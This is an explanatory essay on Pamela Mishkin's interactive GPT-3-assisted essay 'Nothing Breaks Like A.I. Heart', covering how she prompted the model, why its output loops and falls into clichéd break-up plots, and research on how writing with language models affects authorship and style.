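# Pamela Mishkin's "Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart", an essay written with GPT-3

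## What the essay is and how it was made

*Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart* (2021) is an interactive personal essay about a romance that never clearly ended. Pamela Mishkin made it with The Pudding, a digital publication. She worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and wrote the essay with GPT-3, an OpenAI program that continues whatever text a user gives it. Mishkin wrote some of the sentences and GPT-3 generated others. Readers can click to swap phrases or change the course of the story.

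Mishkin got access to GPT-3 in late July 2020, and references that date the essay to 2020 probably give the year she got access instead of the year of publication. The essay was out by 9 March 2021, when FlowingData (2021), a data visualization site, likened it to a cross between choose-your-own-adventure and Mad Libs. Choose-your-own-adventure books let the reader decide at intervals what happens next. Mad Libs is a party game in which players fill the gaps in a story with their own words.

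Mishkin tells her readers, "I am not a writer; I am a machine learning engineer," though she had spent as much of her career on policy as on engineering. She studied computer science and mathematics at Williams College and technology policy at Cambridge, and she says on her web page that her interest at OpenAI is making language models safe and fair. A year after the essay, she was one of the primary authors of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which described how OpenAI had retrained GPT-3 to do what users ask. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning et al., 2023), which she co-wrote, estimated that around 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected by such models.

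### The story and its branches

Thirteen days before she left England for a job in San Francisco, Mishkin matched with a man she calls Omar. He stayed behind to finish a PhD. She ended things, changed her mind too late, and settled for a friendship of unanswered texts and occasional calls, during which he told her about someone new. Any of several moments might have been the end. After two years, with her feelings still unresolved, she asked GPT-3 to write endings, found they were not true, and decided to write her own.

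Near the top of the page, Mishkin explains that GPT-3's words appear in a distinct type style and that a small symbol marks phrases readers can swap by clicking. In a list of things the couple did in Cambridge, one item can be a walk across the Bridge of Sighs, an afternoon on the lawn of King's College, a student pantomime or a college bar crawl. Later, the person waiting at the station can look like someone from an Ezra Pound poem, someone from a book about Hemingway, or a guest at the Chelsea Hotel in Sylvia Plath's day. These swaps change descriptive details but not the plot.

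The plot changes at the circles, which Mishkin calls wheels. Each wheel offers several continuations, some of which end with a message that the story is over and the reader should select another path. The first wheel picks up after Omar promises to move to be with the narrator. In one continuation, she has moved to a new country for "a broke grad student", been dumped, and is only now, a year and a half later, starting to feel like herself. In another, the couple get engaged, move to California, marry and are writing a book together. The story ends in both of these. In the third, the narrator boards the plane, breaks up with Omar, tries to take it back and agrees to be friends, and the essay continues from there.

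So a reader can reach the happy ending within a minute, but has to give it up to read further. Only the unresolved version continues, which suits an essay about a relationship that had no clear ending. A later wheel works the same way. Omar is on the phone, talking about a woman in San Francisco, and the reader picks the voice in which Mishkin answers. If she answers as her friends would ("Never contact me again"), the story ends at once, and if she answers as her teenage self, it ends soon after. It continues if she says "Niiiice!" and lets him talk. Not every wheel is so pointed. In one, Mishkin considers what would have happened if she had flown back to England on a unicorn made of marshmallows (she would have had some good Instagram content).

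None of this clicking sends anything to GPT-3. Readers choose among texts that Mishkin had generated beforehand and, as she acknowledges, cherry-picked.

### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. In Mishkin's example, the prompt is "Hello my name", and the model will usually predict "is" as the next word. To produce a paragraph, the software picks one of the likely next words, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it reaches a set length. The model actually predicts tokens, which may be words or fragments of words.

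*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, which was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The largest share came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from other selected web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The prompt and output together could not exceed 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so Mishkin could give the model a few pages of her story at most.

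A program like GPT-3 writes in whatever voice the prompt sets up. When Mishkin gives it the prompt "Hi, I'm Pamela and Omar doesn't love me", it responds in the first person, as Pamela, with the story of a relationship. It has no information about the real Pamela beyond the prompt, so it models her story on the many other people's breakup stories it was trained on.

Few people could write with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI (2020) opened an API on 11 June instead of publishing the model. Customers sent text to the company's computers and got a completion back. The service began as a private beta, limited to customers and uses that OpenAI had approved. Its reviewers looked most closely at open-ended applications, where anyone could generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and they counted a human in the loop as a safeguard. By these criteria, an essay whose author has picked every output in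 advance is a low-risk use.

The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Today's chat assistants are instruction-tuned, which means they have had further training to follow requests, and a base model can seem perverse to anyone who knows only them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares how the two kinds of model responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. Base GPT-3 replied with more requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. The instruction-tuned model began, "People went to the moon". Although the base model's reply is odd as an answer, it is a sensible prediction, since a line like that on the web may well belong to a list of similar lines.

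Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3 further. The contractors first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. Then the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer, and used its scores as a reward in GPT-3's last round of training. The contractors preferred the final model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

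These figures describe the finished models of 2022, which came out too late for Mishkin to use in her essay. An earlier version, fine-tuned only on written demonstrations, had been available on OpenAI's API since January 2021. It is the most likely candidate for the tuned model Mishkin used, although as an OpenAI employee she may have had access to others.

Users can also steer a base model without further training. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples of the wanted output in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Brown and colleagues contrast this with one-shot prompting, which allows a single example, and zero-shot prompting, which allows only an instruction. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so the examples don't affect later prompts that leave them out.

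One of their tests comes close to what Mishkin needed. The task was to supply the last word of a passage. A plain language model does badly at this because nothing in the passage shows that exactly one word should follow, so the model also gives some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues turned the task into fill-in-the-blank. One sample read "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank, an arrow and the answer, "Bob". With several such samples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 86.4% of the passages right, against 76.2% with none. With only one sample, its score fell to 72.5%, perhaps because a single example is too little to establish a pattern.

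### How Mishkin generated the text

Mishkin explains her method in a short note below the story. All the generated text came from either the base GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on "instruction following" (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). She does not say which model produced which output. Because the two respond so differently to requests, this omission makes it harder to tell what a particular line reveals about GPT-3.

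For the wheels, Mishkin gave the model a few paragraphs of prose, often the story text that appears above the wheel on the page, and let it continue. She didn't need to add instructions, because an unfinished story is the kind of prompt a base model handles best. Her text for one wheel, about a planned visit to London, breaks off mid-sentence: "Around a week before I was due to arrive he..." In one continuation he texts back "Sup?", and the narrator is relieved that a breakup is likely. In what reads as Mishkin's own account, he stops replying, and she lands in London at five in the morning with nowhere to stay. Mishkin adds that she and her collaborators line-edited some of the story afterwards, so the paragraphs on the page don't always match word for word what the model received.

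The swappable phrases mostly came from few-shot prompts. A phrase has to fit its slot in the sentence, and a model left to continue freely would write past the end of the slot. Mishkin therefore wrote a headline, such as "Lists of classic Cambridge activities", and followed it with samples of the sort of phrase she wanted. The prompt below illustrates the technique, using her headline but made-up samples that do not come from the essay.

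```
Lists of classic Cambridge activities

- sharing a punt with far too many people
- eating chips on the steps of the Senate House
- creeping into evensong ten minutes late
-
```

The headline sets the subject, and the three samples set the form, length and tone. Each sample starts with an "-ing" verb so that it can follow "The rest was" in Mishkin's opening paragraph, each is under ten words long, and all share a tone of mild student comedy. After the last dash, the most likely continuation is a fourth item built like the other three. Running the prompt several times will usually give several different items, which suits a slot with interchangeable phrases. Without the samples, a base model might just as easily treat the headline as the title of a travel article and start writing the article.

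A prompt of this kind gives the author a good deal of control, since she can make the samples as leading as she likes. Mishkin writes that she and her collaborators tried not to "shoehorn" responses, and she gives two cases where they were tempted to. At one point in the story she wanted a reference to "American Boy", a song by the British singer Estelle about an American love interest, but could not get the model to produce it. If she put *You've Got Mail* in the prompt, however, GPT-3 returned *Sleepless in Seattle*, another romantic comedy with the same two stars and director, and that felt to her like cheating. Her worry is reasonable, because an author who puts one half of a famous pair in the prompt has almost chosen the other half herself, and the output shows little about the model except that it has learned the pair.

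Omar is a pseudonym, and Mishkin had to choose it carefully because a language model bases its predictions on every word in the prompt, including names. A name can suggest a nationality, a generation or a religion, so a different one might have led the model to describe a different boyfriend. Mishkin did some research to check that Omar was close enough to the real name for the outputs to be reasonable substitutes for those the real name would have produced, and that the details in the essay would not allow anyone to identify the man. She does not describe this research, so readers have to trust that the outputs are similar.

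Mishkin ends her note with the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of each next word more varied at higher values. She kept it between 0.7 and 0.9 except in the passage about texts and calls that go round in circles, where she lowered it so that the model would start repeating itself.

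## Loops, endings and clichés in GPT-3's writing

Some of GPT-3's outputs contain repetition loops, in which the model keeps repeating a phrase or pattern. In the passage for which Mishkin lowered the temperature, the output printed in The Pudding starts "I would text. He would text. I would call. He would call." and continues with crying and apologising in the same paired sentences. In another output, Omar is sorry, then not sorry, then sorry again. A third ends with "I was so stupid" four times in a row.

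Mishkin writes that she and Omar were stuck in a loop too, and she places her own refrain between the model's loops. Three times she texts him, he doesn't respond for a few weeks, and then he calls. He calls first to check in, then to tell her about someone new, and finally about his recent break-up. Her refrain moves the story forward each time, unlike GPT-3's repetition in "I was so stupid". She compares the model's loops to picking petals off a flower. The English rhyme has only two answers, "he loves me" and "he loves me not", but she learns that the French version has five, from "a little" through "to madness" to "not at all".

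### How temperature produces a loop

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Suppose only three words are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

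| Temperature | Top word | Second word | Third word | Top word ten times running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 18% | 4% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 93% |

The middle row shows the lowest setting in Mishkin's usual range. She does not give the lower setting she used for the loops, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

The last column assumes that the scores stay fixed between steps, but in real text they change. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. A third "I was so stupid" is therefore likely to have a higher probability than the second did.

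Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method of choosing tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. When the software always chose the most probable token, as happens when the temperature approaches zero, 73.66% of the passages were repetitive, compared with 0.66% at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.28% for human text. The researchers suspect that people rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row because they avoid stating the obvious.

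### Whether loops are overfitting

Mishkin calls the loops "overfitting" and explains that the model has essentially memorised its training data and assumes everything else should look like it. She then applies the idea to heartbreak, saying that after a break-up you assume nobody will compare and look for a perfect substitute. The analogy describes heartbreak well, but it conflates several things that are distinct in machine learning.

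Overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. Researchers test for it by comparing a model's predictions on its training text with its predictions on text they held back. Brown and colleagues did this and reported that GPT-3 did not overfit "by a significant amount". Memorisation is narrower and means that a model can reproduce a particular passage. A model may memorise a famous poem without overfitting in general. Nothing suggests that GPT-3 copied its four repetitions of "I was so stupid" from anywhere.

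Mishkin's own method is evidence against her explanation. She had to turn the temperature down to get the loops she wanted, but temperature doesn't change the parameters set in training, so an overfitted GPT-3 would be just as overfitted at 0.9 as at 0.2. However, a low temperature only makes the software choose the most probable word more reliably. The repeated word is the most probable one because of training.

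An experiment in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) showed that she is partly right. The researchers measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that had already occurred in it. If "I was so stupid" is written four times, the text has fifteen two-word sequences but only four different ones, so it scores 1 − 4/15, or 73%. They sorted the texts of five datasets by this score, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitively, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training, its output became much less repetitive.

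This ties loops to the training data without treating them as memorisation. Good writing often repeats itself. Mishkin asked GPT-3 for custom pop songs, and the lyric on her page includes "get to know her" four times, as a chorus might. A model that learns from such text that phrases recur is right about writing, but it then repeats them too much.

Li and colleagues' results also partly support Mishkin's remark that larger models are better at avoiding loops. In one family of models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters but more slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a good deal. Further training on instructions reduced repetition only when the instruction data contained little of it. One such dataset cut the repetition score of Meta's Llama 2 model from 48% to 15%, while a more repetitive one raised it to 54%.

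Training data is unlikely to be the whole cause. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared models of similar size that different developers had trained on the same collection of text. He started each model from random pairs of tokens, always took the top prediction, and checked whether the model settled on a token that predicts itself. One small model did so from 43% of the starting points and another from 5%. The test gives the model only two tokens of context at a time, and the effect vanished with sixteen in most of the models he checked, so it is weak evidence about prompts several paragraphs long. Still, the results suggest that two models can learn different habits from the same text.

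Loops became less common in chat assistants and then returned in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. When the software always chose the most likely token, a small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose answers it had been trained to imitate looped in 4%. The small model looped so often because it had learned its training text imperfectly, which is nearly the opposite of overfitting. If it had copied that text too faithfully, it would have looped about as rarely as the larger model.

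Pipis and colleagues illustrate their explanation with simple arithmetic. Suppose the training text takes a step forward 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30% of the time. If the model cannot distinguish the right step forward from four other possible ones, it divides the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, and at a low temperature the model picks it repeatedly. They demonstrated this on an artificial puzzle, not on fiction, but something similar may happen in a story like Mishkin's, because the next real event could be any of a hundred things, each improbable, while another unanswered text is a single likely continuation.

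One of their experiments supports her more directly. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the model behaved almost normally until it happened to repeat itself. After that, the probability of another repetition climbed towards 1. A few pages of repeated text among the billions GPT-3 was trained on might have had the same effect.

A program that starts repeating itself may be unable to stop. Many programs discard unlikely words before choosing the next one, for instance by keeping only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains that once the repeated word alone reaches 90%, the program discards every alternative and the loop is locked, meaning it cannot end. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models sentences repeated up to 200 times. Under this rule, between 71% and 100% of the loops were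 locked by the last ten repetitions, compared with none when the program kept every word. Loops that start by themselves in prose are much rarer. At default settings, one small model looped in none of its responses to prose prompts and in 21% of its responses to prompts that called for structured text. For another small model, the figures were 7% and 16%.

Software can also penalise words that have already appeared, but a strong penalty affects ordinary usage as well as loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a high penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the normal wording. In Mishkin's essay, such a penalty would apply to her refrain as well as GPT-3's loops.

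### Why the endings go wrong

Mishkin attributes GPT-3's trouble with endings to its limits on length. The user requests a certain number of words and the model can handle only so many, so a story may break off mid-sentence or continue past its ending. These two faults have different causes.

A story breaks off mid-sentence when the output reaches the length the user requested. That limit goes to the software that runs the model and is not part of the prompt, so GPT-3 cannot wrap up the story as the limit approaches. The user can continue the story by asking for more text or feeding the unfinished text back in.

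GPT-3 continues a story after the couple have parted for good when more text is a likelier prediction than the end of the document. Mishkin attributes this to the model being told to talk for a certain time, but the requested length is only a maximum, and generation stops early if GPT-3 predicts a special token that marks the end of a document. Continuing is often a sensible guess, since on the web the last line of a story may be followed by another chapter or by readers' comments. The prompt also continues to influence the text. As Mishkin observes, if the prompt contains two characters, you are "forced to engage with them" after they should have moved on.

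A model can also stop too early. When Holtzman and colleagues had the software search widely for the continuation that was most probable as a whole, GPT-2 tended to stop straight after the prompt.

GPT-3's prompt and output together can't exceed 2,048 tokens, so a prompt of 1,500 tokens leaves room for only 548 more, whatever length the user requests. To go further, the user has to drop some of the earlier text, and the model continues without it. An ending can't return to a stolen bicycle from the first page if that page is no longer in the prompt. Later models accept far longer texts, so an essay of this size would now fit comfortably.

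Mishkin rejected GPT-3's endings because they were untrue, even when they were complete, so more room would not have given her the ending she was looking for.

### "Pamela" and the standard break-up

Mishkin attributes GPT-3's readiness to answer as Pamela to the many different authors in its training data and to its lack of self-awareness, "because it is a computer". The first reason is enough, since a model trained on many authors can write in many voices, and the prompt determines which one it uses. For example, a prompt that opened "My client, Pamela" would probably lead to a lawyer's letter, whether or not the model was self-aware.

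GPT-3 wrote in a convincing voice but got the facts wrong. In its outputs, Pamela was upset that Omar had replaced her with someone a few blocks away and had probably told this woman he loved her at the train station. Mishkin writes that she was mostly upset at not knowing whether it was over. They had never really been dating, so they could not really break up, and they had never really been friends, so she had no right to be angry when he disappeared. In her experience, the model struggled with anything more nuanced than boy meets girl, they break up, girl is devastated.

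This is unsurprising, because a train station, an ex and a painful phone call appear together in far more stories about break-ups than about a friendship that nobody has defined. The model is therefore more likely to write a break-up unless the prompt rules it out. Mishkin also admits to editing nuance out of her prompts when the results disappointed her, which would have made a break-up even more likely. Lowering the temperature adds to the effect. In the worked example, going from 1 to 0.7 cuts the third word's share from 9% to 4%, and an unusual turn in a plot will often depend on a less likely word like that.

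At least one of GPT-3's wrong guesses was not a cliché about heartbreak. Omar mentions a "dream job" without naming it, so the model had to fill the gap, and it wrote that Pamela was upset because Omar thought her dream job was managing make-up artists.

Models newer than GPT-3 still tend to write tidy plots. *StoryScope* (2026) compared fiction by people and by AI and found that the AI stories had tighter chains of cause and effect, fewer loose ends and more explicit morals. Human authors used more flashbacks and were more comfortable with ambiguous endings. AI fiction tends to turn a relationship like Mishkin's into a neater story.

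### Whether the output has to be cliché

Mishkin also argues that everything GPT-3 generates is in a sense cliché, "because it's all rooted in everything that has been written before". But people's writing is rooted in earlier writing too. By her own account, Mishkin had drafted her love story in advance from novels and from the Instagram posts of American women studying abroad. If such roots were enough to make a text cliché, all human writing would be cliché. A cliché is a phrase or plot worn out through overuse, so to show that GPT-3 must produce clichés, her argument also needs the premise that the model favours what is common over what is rare.

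There is now good evidence that the original premise is not enough. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same kind of training as the human writers, and 516 general readers with a college education, chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

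When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI passage for quality were about one-eighth their odds of choosing the human one (an odds ratio of 0.13). General readers leaned towards the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 individual authors. After that, the trained readers also preferred the AI, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style, and general readers preferred it by a wider margin.

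The fine-tuned models drew on earlier writing at least as heavily as the others, especially on a single author's books, yet they lost many of the marks of machine prose. Before fine-tuning, the trained readers tended to reject passages that a detection program identified as AI. Stylistic features, above all the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. So clichés were part of what these readers disliked, though apparently not the largest part. The passages were short and the human writers were imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that a model can write a better essay about a person's life than that person can.

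*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the missing premise, that models favour the common choice. The researchers had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and used another program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

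Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a proper standard of comparison, because nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Answers to one request share a subject and a format, and even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two or three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers used the river, and the rest included many rarer images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that the models lean heavily towards common choices but can produce others when asked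 differently.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews several studies that compare AI and human creative writing. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that plot elements recur from one AI story to the next, while human writers rarely recreate one another's plots. An earlier comparison of 5,760 poems by GPT models with 3,874 by people found that the AI poems were much more uniform and relied heavily on rhyme, quatrains and the first person plural. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), which analysed Chinese web fiction using a list of 34 standard plot functions, attributed the dullness of the AI stories to rigid plot templates rather than word choice. Mishkin likewise complained less about GPT-3's phrases than about the story it kept producing.

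Much of this research concerns chat models, which received further training that the base GPT-3 did not, so it cannot establish how much Mishkin's clichés came from the model and how much from her prompts and settings. Both can have a large effect. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), using early results from a study of complete AI-generated novels, reports that the same model writes very different fiction depending on how people access it, what they put in the prompt and how they organise the work.

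## Who wrote the essay

Mishkin published the essay under her own name, although GPT-3 produced some of the text. Whether the model counts as an author depends on what an author does. Authors produce the words, choose among possible versions, shape the story and take responsibility for what is published. In most personal essays one person does all four, so there is little reason to separate them.

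Researchers who study story-writing programs mostly consider only who produced the words. Hongisto (2026), in *Striving towards automated writing*, reviewed papers from roughly the past decade and found that researchers name their program as the writer, treat a smaller human contribution as progress, and do not discuss who is responsible for the story. Hongisto contrasts them with Allison Parrish, a poet who works with text-generating programs and never credits one as an author. Parrish writes that if she publishes a program's output, she is "responsible for its content."

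Choosing which text to keep can matter as much as producing it. Hongisto quotes a computer-generated story in which a woman called Anna cuts her finger again and again. The program's developers printed the story as an example of failure, but Hongisto finds the repetition chilling because it hints at self-harm. They would presumably have rejected GPT-3's four repetitions of "I was so stupid" too, but the line works in the essay because Mishkin wanted a loop and chose to keep this one.

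### Three hard cases

Suppose a reader clicks on the description of the person waiting at the station, and the text changes from an Ezra Pound poem to the Chelsea Hotel. Even if GPT-3 produced the new phrase, Mishkin wrote the samples that set its form, chose to keep it, and built the scene around it. The reader only picks from a short list that she approved.

Hongisto describes a similar mixture in Suspenser, a program that builds suspense stories from 57 events listed by hand. Its developers asked a human author to build stories from the same list, then had readers compare the results. Hongisto objects that "human" and "machine" are poor labels for the two sets, since the developers had decided what could happen in both. Mishkin's samples also constrained GPT-3, though less tightly than a list of events would. If one of the phrases had insulted Omar, his complaint would have been against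 Mishkin and The Pudding, not the reader who clicked on it.

Authorship is harder to judge when Mishkin rewrote a sentence after seeing a suggestion, because the sentence would appear in ordinary type with no sign of the model's influence. She describes reading an output, thinking "Oh that is a really good framing", and forgetting that she had only wanted to be friends. If she then put that framing into her own words, she wrote the sentence but the model helped shape the story. She does not identify any such sentences, so readers cannot tell how many there are.

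Readers can see GPT-3's influence when Mishkin disagrees with it. "Contrary to what the model says, I wasn't devastated," she writes of the fairytale that didn't come true. She would have had no reason to write that without GPT-3's version of the break-up. If she had accepted that version, she might have written only that she was devastated, and nobody would have known where the idea came from.

Mishkin says she wrote the Author's Note, a short statement below the story, "all by myself", presumably meaning that GPT-3 produced none of it. But she wrote it after months of drafting with the model, and in it she complains that she has started to repeat similar phrases. A few lines later, one sentence begins "It's similar to" and the next "It's also similar to". This may be the habit she describes or just an ordinary way to build a paragraph. If her complaint is accurate, GPT-3 may have influenced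 the Note's style even if she wrote every word.

### The argument of the Author's Note

Mishkin opens the Note with a demand she thinks is too simple, that she should cite the model everywhere she used it. Her answer amounts to this argument:

1. Marking generated text shows which words the model produced.
2. Mishkin also cut details from her prompts until the model gave the story she expected.
3. Her own sentences took on the model's habits. They repeated phrases, lost focus midway and fell back on clichés.
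4. Therefore, marking the outputs does not disclose the model's whole influence.

The essay's type style shows readers which phrases came from GPT-3, but not the prompt, the version of the model or the number of outputs Mishkin rejected.

Mishkin's claim about the prompts is the strongest part of her argument, because she could observe herself changing them. When an output looked wrong, she removed detail and nuance from the prompt until the model generated the right explanation, for example that Omar had to run to the station because his bike was stolen. Since the prompts for the wheels were often her own story text, a detail she cut to steer the model may also be missing from the published essay, unless she restored it later. Readers can't see a missing detail, whatever type style the page uses. Her changes to the prompts are enough to establish her conclusion, even if her sentences never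 changed.

Mishkin states in the Note that her writing starts to sound like GPT-3 and that "over time and drafts, the inputs and outputs converge." She is less certain in the essay proper, where she notices that her sentences have become circular and repetitive but is unsure whether she is copying the model or the model is copying her. She also wonders whether she has "been trained on the same inputs", which would mean that she and GPT-3 had both learned their habits from the same love stories.

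The model almost certainly imitated Mishkin's style to some extent, since a base model continues in the style of its prompt. Her choices would have increased the likeness, because a writer is more likely to keep output that fits the surrounding prose. Both could happen without any change in how Mishkin writes. To show such a change, someone would have to compare her prose from before July 2020 with what she wrote alone afterwards, and check whether the later prose was closer to text that GPT-3 had generated from other people's prompts. She mentions teenage journals and drafts in her Notes app, which might supply the earlier samples, but she does not make the comparison.

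Mishkin acknowledges that other influences shape prose too. She likens GPT-3 to an editor, though one far less patient and compassionate than her own, and to a platform that changes how people see what they post on it. Genre has a similar effect. A sceptic could use these comparisons against her, arguing that nobody expects an essayist to list every suggestion from an editor or every habit picked up from novels, and asking why GPT-3 should be different.

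The objection doesn't refute her conclusion, but it does show that no writer could disclose every influence. A more reasonable standard is to disclose the influences that would change how people read the work. Most readers know that publications have editors and that romantic comedies often include farewells at stations, and they can allow for both. But few readers in March 2021 knew how GPT-3 tended to change a story about a break-up. An editor can also check whether a sentence is true by going back to the writer's messages, while GPT-3 had only the prompt.

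### Experiments on convergence

A text written by a person and a model may resemble the model's writing simply because the model wrote some of it. Mishkin also claims that the model changed the sentences she wrote herself. Padmakumar and He (2023) tested both possibilities in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, using a base model and an instruction-tuned one, as Mishkin did.

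For a study of writing with language models, researchers hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with the base GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a tuned model that came after the one Mishkin used. Writers could request five continuations at a time, and they accepted one in about 70% of requests. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the characters in the essays written with it, and InstructGPT supplied 32%.

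Padmakumar and He then reduced each essay to its main points and measured how far these overlapped with the points in other essays on the same topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant, and it was modest, at about 8%. This increase came from the text that InstructGPT contributed. In the parts that people wrote themselves, phrases recurred in the same pattern whether they used GPT-3, InstructGPT or no model.

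This is evidence against Mishkin's claim about her sentences, but it isn't decisive. Each essay in the study took about 15 minutes, while Mishkin worked with GPT-3 on and off for months. Padmakumar and He caution that repeated use might have different effects. They also measured whether writers became more like one another, so they could have missed a writer who picked up the model's habit of losing focus without repeating anyone else's five-word phrases.

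There is better evidence for what Mishkin calls "the power of suggestion". In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to take one side. People whose suggestions favoured social media were twice as likely to argue in favour of it. In a later survey, 45% of them called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most participants did not think the assistant had affected their argument. Nobody had instructed Mishkin's GPT-3 to promote a view of Omar, but its tendency to write standard break-ups could have pushed her in a consistent direction too.

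*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, and found that they had moved from recalling ideas to judging and developing the ideas on the screen. That would be a particular problem in a memoir, where memory is the main check on the story. A writer busy deciding whether a framing is good may forget to ask whether it is true, which is the lapse Mishkin describes.

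Suggestions can also make writing less specific. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces about food, festivals, public figures and a request for leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned earthen lamps and the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and warmth.

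Mishkin, by contrast, removed the missing details from her prompts herself. The loss may still be similar, because a model can more easily continue a generic version of events. Agarwal and colleagues cannot say how much the participants' own sentences changed. GPT-4o supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' pieces and 42% in the Americans', so part of the added similarity came directly from the model.

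Mishkin may not have been able to edit out the model's influence. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing things in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. The participants wrote some pieces alone and revised a model's draft for others, and a program scored how alike the texts were in style. Revision moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the finished texts were still closer to the model's. The participants nevertheless felt that their revised drafts represented them as well as the pieces they had written alone.

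The test may exaggerate the gap, because it compared revised drafts with unassisted writing on other tasks, and people may write vows and apologies differently from other things. The participants also invented the details, and nobody was going to receive the letters. Even so, the result suggests that a writer's feeling that a passage sounds like her is weak evidence that it does. Mishkin was at least suspicious of her own prose, but she may have missed some of the model's habits and mistaken some of her own for the model's.

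In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chat model as they liked. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had no model. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people with no strong opinion may be more willing to let it write for them. Participants who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it.

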